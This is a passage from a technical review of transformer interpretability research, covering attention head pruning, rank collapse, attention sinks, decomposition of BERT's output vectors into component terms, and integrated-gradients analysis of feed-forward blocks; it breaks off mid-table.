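In 2019, several groups found that removing many of BERT's attention patterns barely hurt its performance. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest low mixing as an explanation. If attention adds only a short vector to a long one, removing part of the attention should have a limited effect.

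Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and set the outputs of chosen heads to zero. When they kept only the best head in one layer at a time, accuracy changed by −0.96 to +0.10 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They could remove about 40% of the heads across the model without a noticeable loss, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed more.

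They chose which heads to remove with an importance score, the average size of the product

$$\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss. A head with a short output tends to get a low score, so this method favours removing the heads that add least to the residual.

By contrast, a six-layer translation model lost 13.6 BLEU points, out of about 36, when its last layer of attention from the output sentence to the source sentence was reduced to one head. No residual connection carries the source words into the output side of the model, so that side gets all its information about them through attention.

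Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, kept all the heads but made selected ones give every token the same weight. Flattening a single head in this way raised scores by up to 1.2 points, on the paraphrase task MRPC. Flattening the whole first layer raised the score on RTE, a small entailment task, by 3.2 points. On the larger datasets MNLI and QNLI, flattening a layer could lower scores by up to 0.2 points. Chance probably explains part of the largest gains, because they are the best results from 144 heads or 12 layers on small test sets, and 1.2 points on MRPC is only about five of 408 examples. But flattening a randomly chosen head also raised scores on average on both MRPC and RTE.

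Flattening a head removes its learned pattern but still lets context through. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, separated these two effects. They replaced each head's attention map with its average over many texts, so that the weights no longer depended on the input, and trained a classifier on the frozen model's vectors. Across six models and six tasks, replacing every head lowered scores by 8% on average, and replacing half of them usually cost little or nothing. For RoBERTa-base they also tried simpler replacements:

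| Attention in every head | Finding names | Part of speech | Entailment (MNLI) | Grammaticality (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Fixed average map | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Fixed weights that fall with distance | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| None | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

Without attention, the score for finding names fell from 0.92 to 0.57, but a fixed attention map recovered nearly all of the loss. This task therefore depends much more on having context than on choosing it anew for each sentence, while judging grammaticality depends on both. Attention's contribution can be essential even when its vector is short. Low mixing explains why some heads can be removed with little harm, but it doesn't imply that the model could work without attention.

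The models that performed best also lost the most performance when their attention maps were fixed. Masked-word prediction suffered more than the other tasks, which Hassid and colleagues attribute to the models' specialisation in it. ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, lost much less on masked-word prediction, but it was also much worse at it to begin with.

An average over heads also hides large differences between them. In BERT-large, *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) removed all the heads whose attention maps show vertical stripes, usually from heavy weights on [SEP] or [CLS]. Accuracy on a question-answering test fell by less than 1.5%. Removing the heads that attend along the diagonal (to the token itself or its neighbours) made the model useless. The small loss from removing the striped heads fits the short vectors that norm-based analysis found for [SEP] and [CLS]. *Garbage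 Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to causal models and finds that heads with most of their weight on the first token are good candidates for removal.

Kobayashi and colleagues also cite a study of brain activity, but it fits their explanation less well. In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019), Toneva and Wehbe used BERT's hidden vectors to predict recordings of brain activity as people read. Making attention uniform in one of the shallow layers improved the predictions for contexts of up to 25 words, while doing so in a deep layer other than the last made them worse. If only the size of attention's contribution mattered, making attention uniform should do more harm in the shallow layers, because they mix more.

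Large causal models can also work without attention in some layers, depending on the task. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped attention in the top layers of several models. Some models held up surprisingly well on three of four datasets, including news summaries and questions about capital cities. On arithmetic exercises, every model fell to chance, presumably because every token in a sum matters. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that attention matters more when such a model must represent a whole document in the vector of its last token. Without enough attention layers, that vector no longer distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

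### Attention without residual connections

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that in a network made only of attention, the hidden vectors quickly become identical at every position. This is called rank collapse, because a table with identical rows has rank 1.

Attention tends to make the vectors at different positions more alike because it takes weighted averages of them. If every position gave equal weight to every token, all positions would get the same vector after one layer. Learned weights differ between positions, but these differences depend on the positions' own vectors, so they shrink as the vectors become alike.

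Let $R_l$ measure how much the vectors differ between positions after layer $l$. Attention scores multiply queries by keys, and softmax ignores anything that a query adds equally to all its scores. The differences in weights between positions are therefore at most proportional to $R_l^2$. These weights multiply vectors that themselves differ by about $R_l$, which gives

$$R_{l+1} \le C\, R_l^3$$

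where $C$ depends on the number of heads and the size of their matrices. With $C = 1$ and a starting difference of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. It guarantees collapse only when $C$ and the starting differences are small enough, but in experiments Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside that range.

Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT and two related models, Albert and XLNet, and ran them on passages of 128 tokens. The vectors converged rapidly in all three, both before and after training. In theory, feed-forward networks slow this convergence, but here they did not seem to help. Dong and colleagues warn that this is not a fair test of the feed-forward networks, because removing the residual connections gives them inputs unlike any they were trained on.

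Residual connections prevent the collapse by letting information bypass attention. One can write a network's output as a sum over paths, where each path either passes through one head or skips attention at each layer. The path that skips attention at every layer carries the input through unchanged. When Dong and colleagues tested paths separately in small trained models, paths through one attention layer did much better than chance, but long paths did only a little better than chance.

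The BERT-base ratio suggests something similar. If 18.8% of each block's output came from context and these shares multiplied across blocks, 83% of the final vector would have been mixed with context three times or fewer. This estimate uses the same rough rule as the 8% figure, so it is only an illustration.

Researchers disagree about whether layer normalisation helps prevent collapse. Dong and colleagues concluded that it plays no role. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) describes a later proof that it can help in transformers, but *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) argues that a 2024 result of this kind by Wu and colleagues does not extend to self-attention.

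Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, calculated how strong the residual connection has to be at the start of training. They track $\rho$, the average cosine similarity between positions, which reaches 1 when all vectors point the same way. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the residual connection and $\sigma$ the scale of the value matrix. For very long texts and small query and key weights, and without the feed-forward block, their equations for BERT's arrangement simplify to

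$$\frac{\rho_{\text{new}}}{1-\rho_{\text{new}}} = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda^2}\right)\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If $\lambda = \sigma$, the quantity $\rho/(1-\rho)$ doubles in every block, so a similarity of 0.01 would grow to 0.98 after 12 blocks. With a residual three times as strong, it would reach 0.03 after 12 blocks and 0.85 after 60. Deeper models therefore need a stronger residual or a weaker attention output to keep similarity low.

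Larger query and key weights do not solve the problem, because above a critical size each position attends to a few tokens determined by the random starting weights, and a residual connection cannot correct this. When Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer BERT models on simple stories, those that started in either of these conditions failed to learn, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that similarity grows much more slowly when normalisation comes before each component.

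These results describe untrained networks, while the mixing ratio describes trained ones. Still, they suggest that a 12- or 24-layer model with much stronger mixing might be unable to keep its positions distinct, and so that a low ratio in BERT is not simply a sign of wasted attention.

In *Force without transmission* (2026), weakening the residual connection in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters caused a collapse in which the vectors lost their distinctness. Adding a training objective to counter the collapse did not help, because almost none of the correction reached the attention weights responsible. Restoring the residual connection made the vectors distinct again, but the loss did not return to the level of a healthy network.

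Too much mixing can be a problem even with residual connections. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that large causal models use attention sinks to limit mixing. One head of Gemma 7B attended to the apostrophe when it was the previous token, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start-of-text token had the shortest, so attending to the start-of-text token left the residual almost unchanged.

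Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread through Gemma's hidden vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start-of-text token. Some of this spread may come from a malfunction instead of normal mixing, because removing the token can damage a model. In a small model that always had the token in training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

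In their training experiments, which avoid this problem, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained on longer texts. Sinks are also more common in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version, which has 126 layers.

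## Splitting BERT's output into input, attention, feed-forward and bias terms

The context-mixing ratio describes one attention block at a time and leaves out the feed-forward blocks. To see what all the components do to a vector together, Mickus and colleagues followed every addition through to the end of the network. They wrote BERT's vector $e$ at a given position as a sum of four terms:

$$e = i + h + f + c$$

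The input term $i$ is what remains of the vector that entered the first layer. The attention term $h$ collects the attention outputs from every layer, and the feed-forward term $f$ collects the feed-forward networks' outputs. The bias term $c$ contains the learned constants and the means that layer normalisation subtracts.

### Following each addition to the output

Let $D_k$ stand for the rescaling in the $k$-th layer normalisation, that is, the division by the standard deviation and the multiplication by the learned values. Suppose that attention adds $a$ to the incoming vector $x$, and that the feed-forward network then adds $r$. Leaving out the two components' own biases, one layer computes

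$$z = D_1(x + a - m_1) + \beta_1, \qquad y = D_2(z + r - m_2) + \beta_2$$

Substituting $z$ into the second equation gives

$$y = \underbrace{D_2D_1x}_{\text{input}} + \underbrace{D_2D_1a}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{D_2r}_{\text{feed-forward}} + \underbrace{\beta_2 + D_2(\beta_1 - m_2) - D_2D_1m_1}_{\text{biases}}$$

Each further layer rescales the existing terms twice more and adds its own attention, feed-forward and bias contributions. BERT-base has 24 normalisations in its 12 layers, plus one before the first layer. All 25 rescale the input, but only the last one rescales the output of the final feed-forward network. When Mickus and colleagues added the four terms back together, the sum matched BERT's actual vectors to within $10^{-7}$.

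The learned constant in the value vectors also belongs in the bias term. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, its output includes this constant in full, however those weights are distributed.

The normalisations change the input term $i$ only by scaling each dimension by a fixed learned amount and multiplying the whole term by one number that depends on the sentence. The direction of $i$ therefore depends only on the word, its position and which of the two sentences it belongs to, so $i$ on its own would identify the word however short the vector became.

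### Turning four vectors into four shares

To compare the terms, Mickus and colleagues defined the importance of a term $t$ as its dot product with the whole vector, divided by the whole vector's squared length:

$$\mu(t) = \frac{t \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

The four shares always add to one, because the four dot products add up to the dot product of $e$ with itself:

$$\mu(i) + \mu(h) + \mu(f) + \mu(c) = \frac{(i + h + f + c)\cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert^2} = \frac{e \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert^2} = 1$$

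Here is an invented example with two-number vectors:

| Term | Vector | Length | Dot product with (2, 1) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Attention | (−1, 2) | 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Biases | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Whole vector | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 5 | 1 |

The attention term is the longest of the four, and norm-based analysis would assign it 40% of their combined length. Its share here is zero because it is perpendicular to the whole vector, (2, 1). A term with zero share can still change the result a great deal: removing the attention term would leave (3, −1), which points 45 degrees away from the whole vector. A term that points against the whole vector has a negative share.

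### The shares in BERT-base

Mickus and colleagues measured each term's share on 10,000 sentences (almost 900,000 tokens) from European Parliament debates. The input term is the largest at first but falls to 0.045 at the last layer. The feed-forward term has a share of at least 0.4 in most layers. The attention term does not average above 0.3 at any layer and is barely larger than the bias term. The bias term is the largest at layer 11 and makes up as much as 23% of the final vector.

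The input share of 0.045 is based on squared lengths. If the input term were perpendicular to the other three, its share would be the square of its relative length, so a share of 0.045 would make it 21% as long as the whole vector. A linear map can amplify a component of that size, so the low share is compatible with Brunner and colleagues recovering 93% of tokens from the last layer.

The bias term varies much less between positions than its share suggests. It is always a combination of the same 50 vectors, two for each normalisation, in different amounts. It pushes all of BERT's vectors towards the same region, which probably helps explain why vectors for unrelated words tend to point in similar directions.

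### What each term can predict

Mickus and colleagues then tested what information the terms contain. For masked-word prediction, they chose 15% of the tokens and altered them as in BERT's training. They tried to name the original tokens with BERT's own output layer and with new linear classifiers trained on particular terms. They also trained classifiers to pick the right sense of an ambiguous word and to find names in tweets. The table gives average scores, as accuracy for the masked words and word senses and as F1 for the names:

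| Terms used | Masked words, BERT's output layer | Masked words, new classifier | Word senses | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.1 | 15.1 | 58.1 | 13.3 |
| Attention | 39.6 | 49.3 | 66.7 | 32.9 |
| Feed-forward | 1.4 | 53.8 | 64.6 | 30.8 |
| Biases | 4.4 | 9.7 | 57.3 | 5.1 |
| Feed-forward and biases | 48.8 | 53.7 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
| All except feed-forward | 35.2 | 49.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| All four | 57.3 | 55.7 | 66.0 | 32.3 |

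The feed-forward term is the best single term for predicting masked words, but only with a new classifier. BERT's own output layer can predict almost none of them from this term unless the biases are added back. Adding the biases doesn't improve the new classifier's predictions, so they seem to act as an offset that the output layer needs, not as information about the word.

A term's share is a poor guide to how much information it carries about the word. The input term has a share of 0.045 but holds the visible words in full. Its accuracy of 15.1% is almost exactly what one would expect from a classifier that copied every visible word and answered "the" at every [MASK]. BERT's recipe leaves 10% of the chosen tokens unchanged, and "the" makes up about 6% of the answers, so such a classifier would be right about 15% of the time (10% plus 6% of the 80% that are masked). The biases have a share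 of up to 0.23 but raise accuracy only from the 6% for always guessing "the" to 9.7%.

The attention term did best at identifying word senses, and leaving the feed-forward term out of the full vector slightly improved accuracy. The gain is only 0.7 points on about 18,000 test words, but leaving the term out also gave better results in a separate test using nearest neighbours. The input and bias terms barely beat the 57% accuracy of always choosing a word's most common sense. This is expected for the input term, because its direction is the same for every sense of "bank" at a given position.

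The scores for names are too noisy to rank attention against the feed-forward networks. One combination of terms scored between 14 and 34 across five runs. Fine-tuning had a clearer effect. In a copy of BERT fine-tuned to find names in news text, the score on tweets rose from 32.9 to 39.3 for the attention term and from 30.8 to 38.7 for the feed-forward term.

Fine-tuning also made the input and bias terms a much smaller part of the vector, both in the names model and in another copy fine-tuned to answer questions. The feed-forward term remained the largest in the final layer of both. The attention shares changed most, judging by how weakly they correlated with those in the original BERT. In the names model, most changes were in layer 8 and above, while the question-answering model already differed in its first layer of attention. The two sets of changes had little in common, so they probably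 depend on the task.

### How attention's work ends up in the feed-forward term

Mickus and colleagues ask whether anyone can explain a Transformer by studying attention alone if attention accounts for only 30% of the vector. The question is fair, but the shares do not show that feed-forward networks gather context. Each feed-forward network processes one position at a time, so everything in the feed-forward term that reflects other words must first have come through attention. That information is counted in the feed-forward term because the feed-forward network was the last to transform it.

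The order of the components also favours a longer feed-forward term, because in every layer attention's output goes through one more normalisation than the feed-forward output. If both components added equally long vectors in the same direction, and each normalisation shrank its input to 0.8 of its length, the feed-forward term would end up 1.25 times as long as the attention term because it comes second. Mickus and colleagues think this order likely affects the sizes of the terms in BERT, but did not measure by how much.

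The four terms also depend on one another. As with the split by token, subtracting one term from the sum does not give the vector BERT would produce without that component, because removing the component would also change the divisors and the later attention weights.

Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, did remove components, working backwards from BERT-base's last layer. They fine-tuned and tested each reduced model on part of the entailment dataset MNLI. Removing attention lowered accuracy as much as removing whole layers, and more than removing feed-forward networks, especially once the removals reached the middle of the model. This is the opposite of the ranking by share, and it makes sense if the feed-forward networks depend on attention's output.

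The feed-forward blocks still matter. Zhao and colleagues also trained six-layer BERT models from scratch, and leaving out these blocks lowered the average score on nine language tasks from 74.5 to 69.6. Adding attention layers to restore the original number of parameters raised the score only to 70.9. Also adding a non-linear function after each attention layer raised it to 72.3.

Some evidence supports treating the layers' outputs as separate additions. Swapping two neighbouring layers in a fine-tuned BERT-base lowered its performance by only about 2% on average. The drop should have been much larger if each layer depended strongly on the exact output of the one before.

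### How non-linear the feed-forward networks are

If feed-forward networks were linear, their output could be split by source, as attention's can. Mickus and colleagues tested this by fitting the best linear map from each network's inputs to its outputs, using all of the nearly 900,000 tokens. The map left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The feed-forward term is therefore the only part of the sum that simple algebra cannot break down further.

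Zhao and colleagues also trained linear maps to imitate BERT's feed-forward networks and measured the match by cosine similarity. The networks became less linear over the first three layers, stayed about the same until layer 10 and then became more linear. When they replaced the networks with these linear maps and fine-tuned BERT, it did about as well as with no feed-forward networks at all. The non-linear part of the networks seems to be the useful part, although fine-tuning may also have let the rest of the model make up for a missing linear map.

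Their scores may underestimate how linear the networks are, because they trained the maps step by step. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) found that a map trained this way explained about 25% of the variance in one GPT-2 network after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution explained 95%. Mickus and colleagues used the exact solution, so their figures avoid this problem.

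With exact solutions for every layer of three small causal models, Whipp found large differences even between neighbouring layers:

| Model | Lowest share of variance explained | Highest share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22% | 99.6% |
| Pythia-160m | 45% | 99% |
| llama-160m | 37% | 98% |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and non-linear function, but they are linear in different layers. Linearity must therefore depend on training, and BERT's 30% to 60% may not hold for another model of the same design.

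A high share of explained variance can also be misleading. In the GPT-2 network where the linear map explained 99.6% of the total variance, it explained only 16% in the median dimension, because one dimension with very large values dominated the total. Explained variance is also a poor guide to how well the model predicts when it uses the map. A linear map explained 96% of the variance in llama-160m's first feed-forward network, but using it in the model raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 76. In GPT-2's first layer, a linear map explained 79%, but using it raised perplexity by only 2.6. BERT's unexplained variance therefore doesn't measure the fraction of feed-forward work that a linear map would lose.

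### Whether the terms track a model's performance

Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, tested whether splits like this say anything about how well a model works. They used translation models instead of BERT, because standard scores for translation quality exist. The importance measure is the product of two simpler numbers, and they studied these separately:

$$\mu(t) = \frac{\lVert t \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert} \times \cos(t, e)$$

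They trained six models to translate into English. Three used the same Russian data with different random seeds, and the other three used Slavic, Indo-European or still more varied source languages. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and compared pairs of saved versions to test whether translation quality changed when a term's relative length or angle did.

The two were often correlated when averaged over a test set of 19,425 sentences, but the strength of the correlation varied even between models trained on the same data. The correlation between the angle of the bias term and quality was 0.10 in one Russian model and 0.41 in another. Correlations were often much lower for individual sentences. Mickus and Vázquez also compared how the terms developed during training. When they split the vectors by component, some terms developed more similarly in the three Russian models than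 in models with different training data, but no terms did when they split the vectors by token.

Some correlation with average quality is unsurprising, since both the vectors and the translations change during training. The results give little reason to think that the size of a term explains a particular output. They also suggest caution about generalizing from one model, and the BERT-base shares come from a single pretrained model. Kobayashi and colleagues found almost the same mixing ratio in 25 retrained copies of BERT-base, but the four shares still need the same test.

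### Additions in large causal models

Because most large causal models normalise only each component's input, the sum is much simpler for them. The vector after $L$ layers is the input plus every output so far, with no rescaling in between:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + r_l)$$

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the length of each output relative to the vector it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school-level maths problems, this ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network and dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention. It rose again in the last few layers.

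Some decline is inevitable in such a model, because each new output is added to a vector that has been growing since the first layer. In BERT, by contrast, normalisation keeps shrinking earlier additions, which favours later ones. If all outputs were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the 26th would be a fifth as long as the vector it was added to, and the 101st a tenth as long. This decline is gradual, so it does not explain a sharp drop in the middle.

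The outputs changed direction at the same point. In the first half, after the first few layers, they mostly pointed against the carried vector, which suggests that they removed content from it. In the second half, they pointed with it and strengthened what was already there.

To test how later layers depend on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed them little, but it affected the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They then skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half this way had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Late layers therefore seem to refine the prediction at their own position, while earlier ones prepare information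 that other positions use. The norms alone would not have shown this, because a late layer adds a relatively short vector even though the prediction depends on it.

The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results. In Qwen 3, another family of causal models, the pattern was weaker in the 8B and 14B versions. In the 32B version, by contrast, the early layers seemed to collect information without building on results computed at earlier tokens, and the exchange between tokens started only around layer 40.

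Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the same transition in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned versions, outputs began to strengthen the carried vector 58% to 69% of the way through the network on a test of choosing sensible endings, with no clear trend by size. Harder problems and extra training in reasoning made no consistent difference. The exact point depends heavily on the method. When they looked instead for the layer where the model's top five predictions start to resemble its final ones, they found it 86% to 97% of the way through.

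Similar vectors in neighbouring layers are weaker evidence that late layers do little. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show that addition alone makes the vectors similar. If every layer adds a vector of equal size that is unrelated to the others, the standard similarity score between layers $l$ and $m$ (with $l < m$) is $l/m$. Layers 40 and 50 would score 0.8 even though each of the ten layers between them had added something new. In 15 of 16 causal models, the vectors were more alike than this, largely because the layers' outputs were correlated. Gahtan and colleagues warn that even this extra similarity does not prove that a model leaves layers unused.

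These models all predict the next token, but *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the layer-skipping test to protein models, including masked models such as ESM2, which learns to fill in hidden amino acids much as BERT fills in words. The test skips a layer at some positions and measures the effect at other, masked positions. As in Llama, late layers had little effect, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. All the masked and diffusion models also had a second region of weak effects in their early layers, and in one of them, ESM3, the weakest effects were mainly there. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers may refine each position's own features before other positions use them.

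The starting weights of a masked diffusion model of text may matter as much as its training task. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), the similarity between neighbouring layers in Dream, which began as a causal model, closely resembles that in the causal model Qwen 2.5. Evidently, a model can learn to fill in masks and still divide work between its layers much as it did before.

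## How feed-forward blocks change the mixture of tokens

The feed-forward networks supply the largest term in most layers of BERT's output, but splitting the output into terms does not show which tokens contributed to that one. A feed-forward network cannot bring information from "river" into the vector at "bank", but it can strengthen or weaken what attention has already added from "river". In their 2023 paper on feed-forward blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues extended norm-based analysis to measure the size of this effect.

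### How the network reweights a mixture

Suppose a feed-forward block has two inner units, and after the first matrix token A contributes (−4, 1) and token B contributes (1, 3). A's contribution is larger, with a norm of 4.12 against 3.16 for B. The non-linear function acts on the sum, (−3, 4). ReLU changes the −3 to zero, so its output is (0, 4). A's part of that output is (0, 1) and B's is (0, 3), so B now contributes three times as much as A.

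A loses most of its contribution because nearly all of it was in a unit that switched off. Whether that unit switches off depends on both tokens: if B had contributed (5, 3), the first unit would have received 1 instead of −3 and stayed on, and A would have kept its −4. A matrix can also lengthen one token's part more than another's, but its effect on A's part doesn't depend on what B contributes. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) makes the general point that the feed-forward network can transform the differences attention produces before they reach later layers.

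ReLU makes this example easy to split because each unit is either on or off. BERT uses GELU, a smooth curve that lets part of the input through. Because $g(a+b)$ does not equal $g(a)+g(b)$ for such a curve, norm-based analysis needs a rule for dividing the output between the tokens.

### Integrated gradients

Kobayashi and colleagues took their rule from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who wanted to explain a network's prediction by its inputs. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input $x'$, the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

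$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

An ordinary gradient measures the slope only at the end of this line. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although raising it from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Along the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct credit of 1.

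The credits always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness. To see why, write $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ for the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of all the credits on the right.

Kobayashi and colleagues use integrated gradients only for the activation function $g$, because every other step in the layer can be split exactly into contributions from each token. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the tokens' contributions to one inner unit, with the learned bias as one more contribution, and let $s$ be their sum. The baseline sets every contribution to zero. Since $g(0) = 0$, the credits the method assigns to the contributions add up to exactly $g(s)$.

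The integral has a simple solution here, because the tokens affect the unit only through their sum:

$$a_j\int_0^1 g'(\alpha s)\,d\alpha = a_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}$$

GELU multiplies $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $s$, so the factor $g(s)/s$ is $\Phi(s)$. Each of BERT's 3,072 inner units therefore multiplies all the tokens' contributions to it by a single factor between 0 and 1, which leaves their proportions within that unit unchanged. The activation function changes the mixture only because different tokens contribute to different units. In the example with A and B, GELU's factors would be about 0.001 and 1, which gives almost the same result as ReLU.

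The calculation for a whole layer then runs as follows:

1. Split the attention block's output into one vector per token, as in the earlier analysis.
2. Multiply each vector by the first feed-forward matrix.
3. Multiply each inner unit by its factor.
4. Multiply by the second feed-forward matrix.
5. Add back each token's vector from step 1, for the residual connection.
6. Normalise, using the same divisor for every token.

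The lengths of the tokens' vectors give an attention map after step 1, 4, 5 or 6. Comparing two of these maps shows what the steps between them did.

The formula for step 5 in the paper's appendix adds the residual only to the token's own part. This is correct for the residual around attention, which carries a single token's vector, but wrong for the residual around the feed-forward network, which carries a mixture of tokens. With the printed formula, the parts would not add up to the output. This is probably an error in the write-up. If the code had the same error, it would distort the results for the residual connection and the second normalisation, but not the results for the feed-forward network itself.

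### Other ways to divide the credit

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that the credits also add up along other paths from the baseline to the input, so completeness alone does not single out integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proposes other sets of conditions that do single out the method.

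The best-known alternative to integrated gradients is the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the tokens one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. In the example, this gives A (−0.5, 1) and B (0.5, 3), compared with (0, 1) and (0, 3) from integrated gradients. B's share of the two vectors' combined length is 73% with Shapley values and 75% with integrated gradients.

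The two methods can also disagree. If a function returns the smaller of two numbers and is given 1 and 3, integrated gradients attribute the whole result to the 1, while the Shapley value attributes half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the methods on BERT-tiny, using ten inputs of at most 15 tokens, and found that they gave similar results. They could not run a larger comparison because the Shapley calculation took more than 15 minutes for a single 15-token input, compared with less than a second for integrated gradients.

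The choice of baseline may matter more. Suppose an inner ReLU unit has a bias of −3, and "soap" and "opera" each add 2. Either word alone leaves the unit off, but together they bring it to 1. If the baseline sets everything to zero, each word gets 2 and the bias gets −3. A baseline could instead remove the words but keep the bias, since the network never runs without its bias. The unit would then stay off for the first three quarters of the line, and each word would get only 0.5. For a unit that is always on, both baselines give each word 2. The zero baseline therefore gives relatively more credit for units that respond only to combinations, which are the units most likely to show up as an effect of the feed-forward network. The Shapley comparison does not test this, because it also used zero as its reference.

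*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023), a method that follows each token's contribution through the whole model to its prediction, also covers the activation function. It is meant to explain the model's decisions, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues study what each component does. They describe DecompX's treatment of the activation function as a coarse linear approximation. But if DecompX uses a line from the origin to the actual point on the curve, the slope is $g(s)/s$, and the two methods divide the output in exactly the same way.

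### How much the maps change

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed 11 masked language models: BERT in six sizes, three more copies of BERT-base trained with different random seeds, and RoBERTa in two sizes. They also analysed two causal models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million. The texts were the Wikipedia sequences from the earlier studies and 872 sentences from film reviews. For the masked models, they masked the same share of tokens as in those studies.

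To measure the change from one map to another, they listed all the entries of each map, computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists, and reported $1-\rho$. A score of 0 means that the entries stay in the same order, and a score of 1 means that the two orders are unrelated. These are the averages over all layers on Wikipedia:

| Component | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
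| Layer normalisation | 0.27 | 0.38 |

If the entries are roughly normally distributed, a score of 0.21 means that about one in five pairs of entries changes order. So the network alters the mixture, though less than normalisation does.

In BERT-base, the feed-forward network had its largest effect in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11, and normalisation had its largest effect in layers 10 and 11. The other masked models also showed larger changes in their middle and late layers. In GPT-2 and OPT, the feed-forward networks changed the maps most in the early layers. Kobayashi and colleagues leave open whether the training task or the position of the normalisation explains the difference, which is hard to tell from only two small causal models.

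The score gives every entry equal weight. A map for 122 tokens has 14,884 entries, of which only 122 show what a token contributes to its own position. Most of the others are small. Changes in the order of these tiny contributions could therefore produce a high score. A large drop in every token's own share could have little effect on the order, and so on the score. The score of 0.21 is therefore not comparable with the context-mixing ratio of 18.8%, and it doesn't show whether the network increases or reduces the total contribution of context.

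### Which pairs of tokens gain most

To see what kinds of changes the feed-forward network makes, Kobayashi and colleagues rescaled the maps from before and after it and subtracted one from the other. They averaged the differences for each pair of word pieces, leaving out each position's contribution to itself and pairs that occurred only once. One of the researchers sorted the 50 pairs with the largest increases in each layer into linguistic categories.

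Some of the most amplified pairs in BERT-base were:

| Layer | Pairs |
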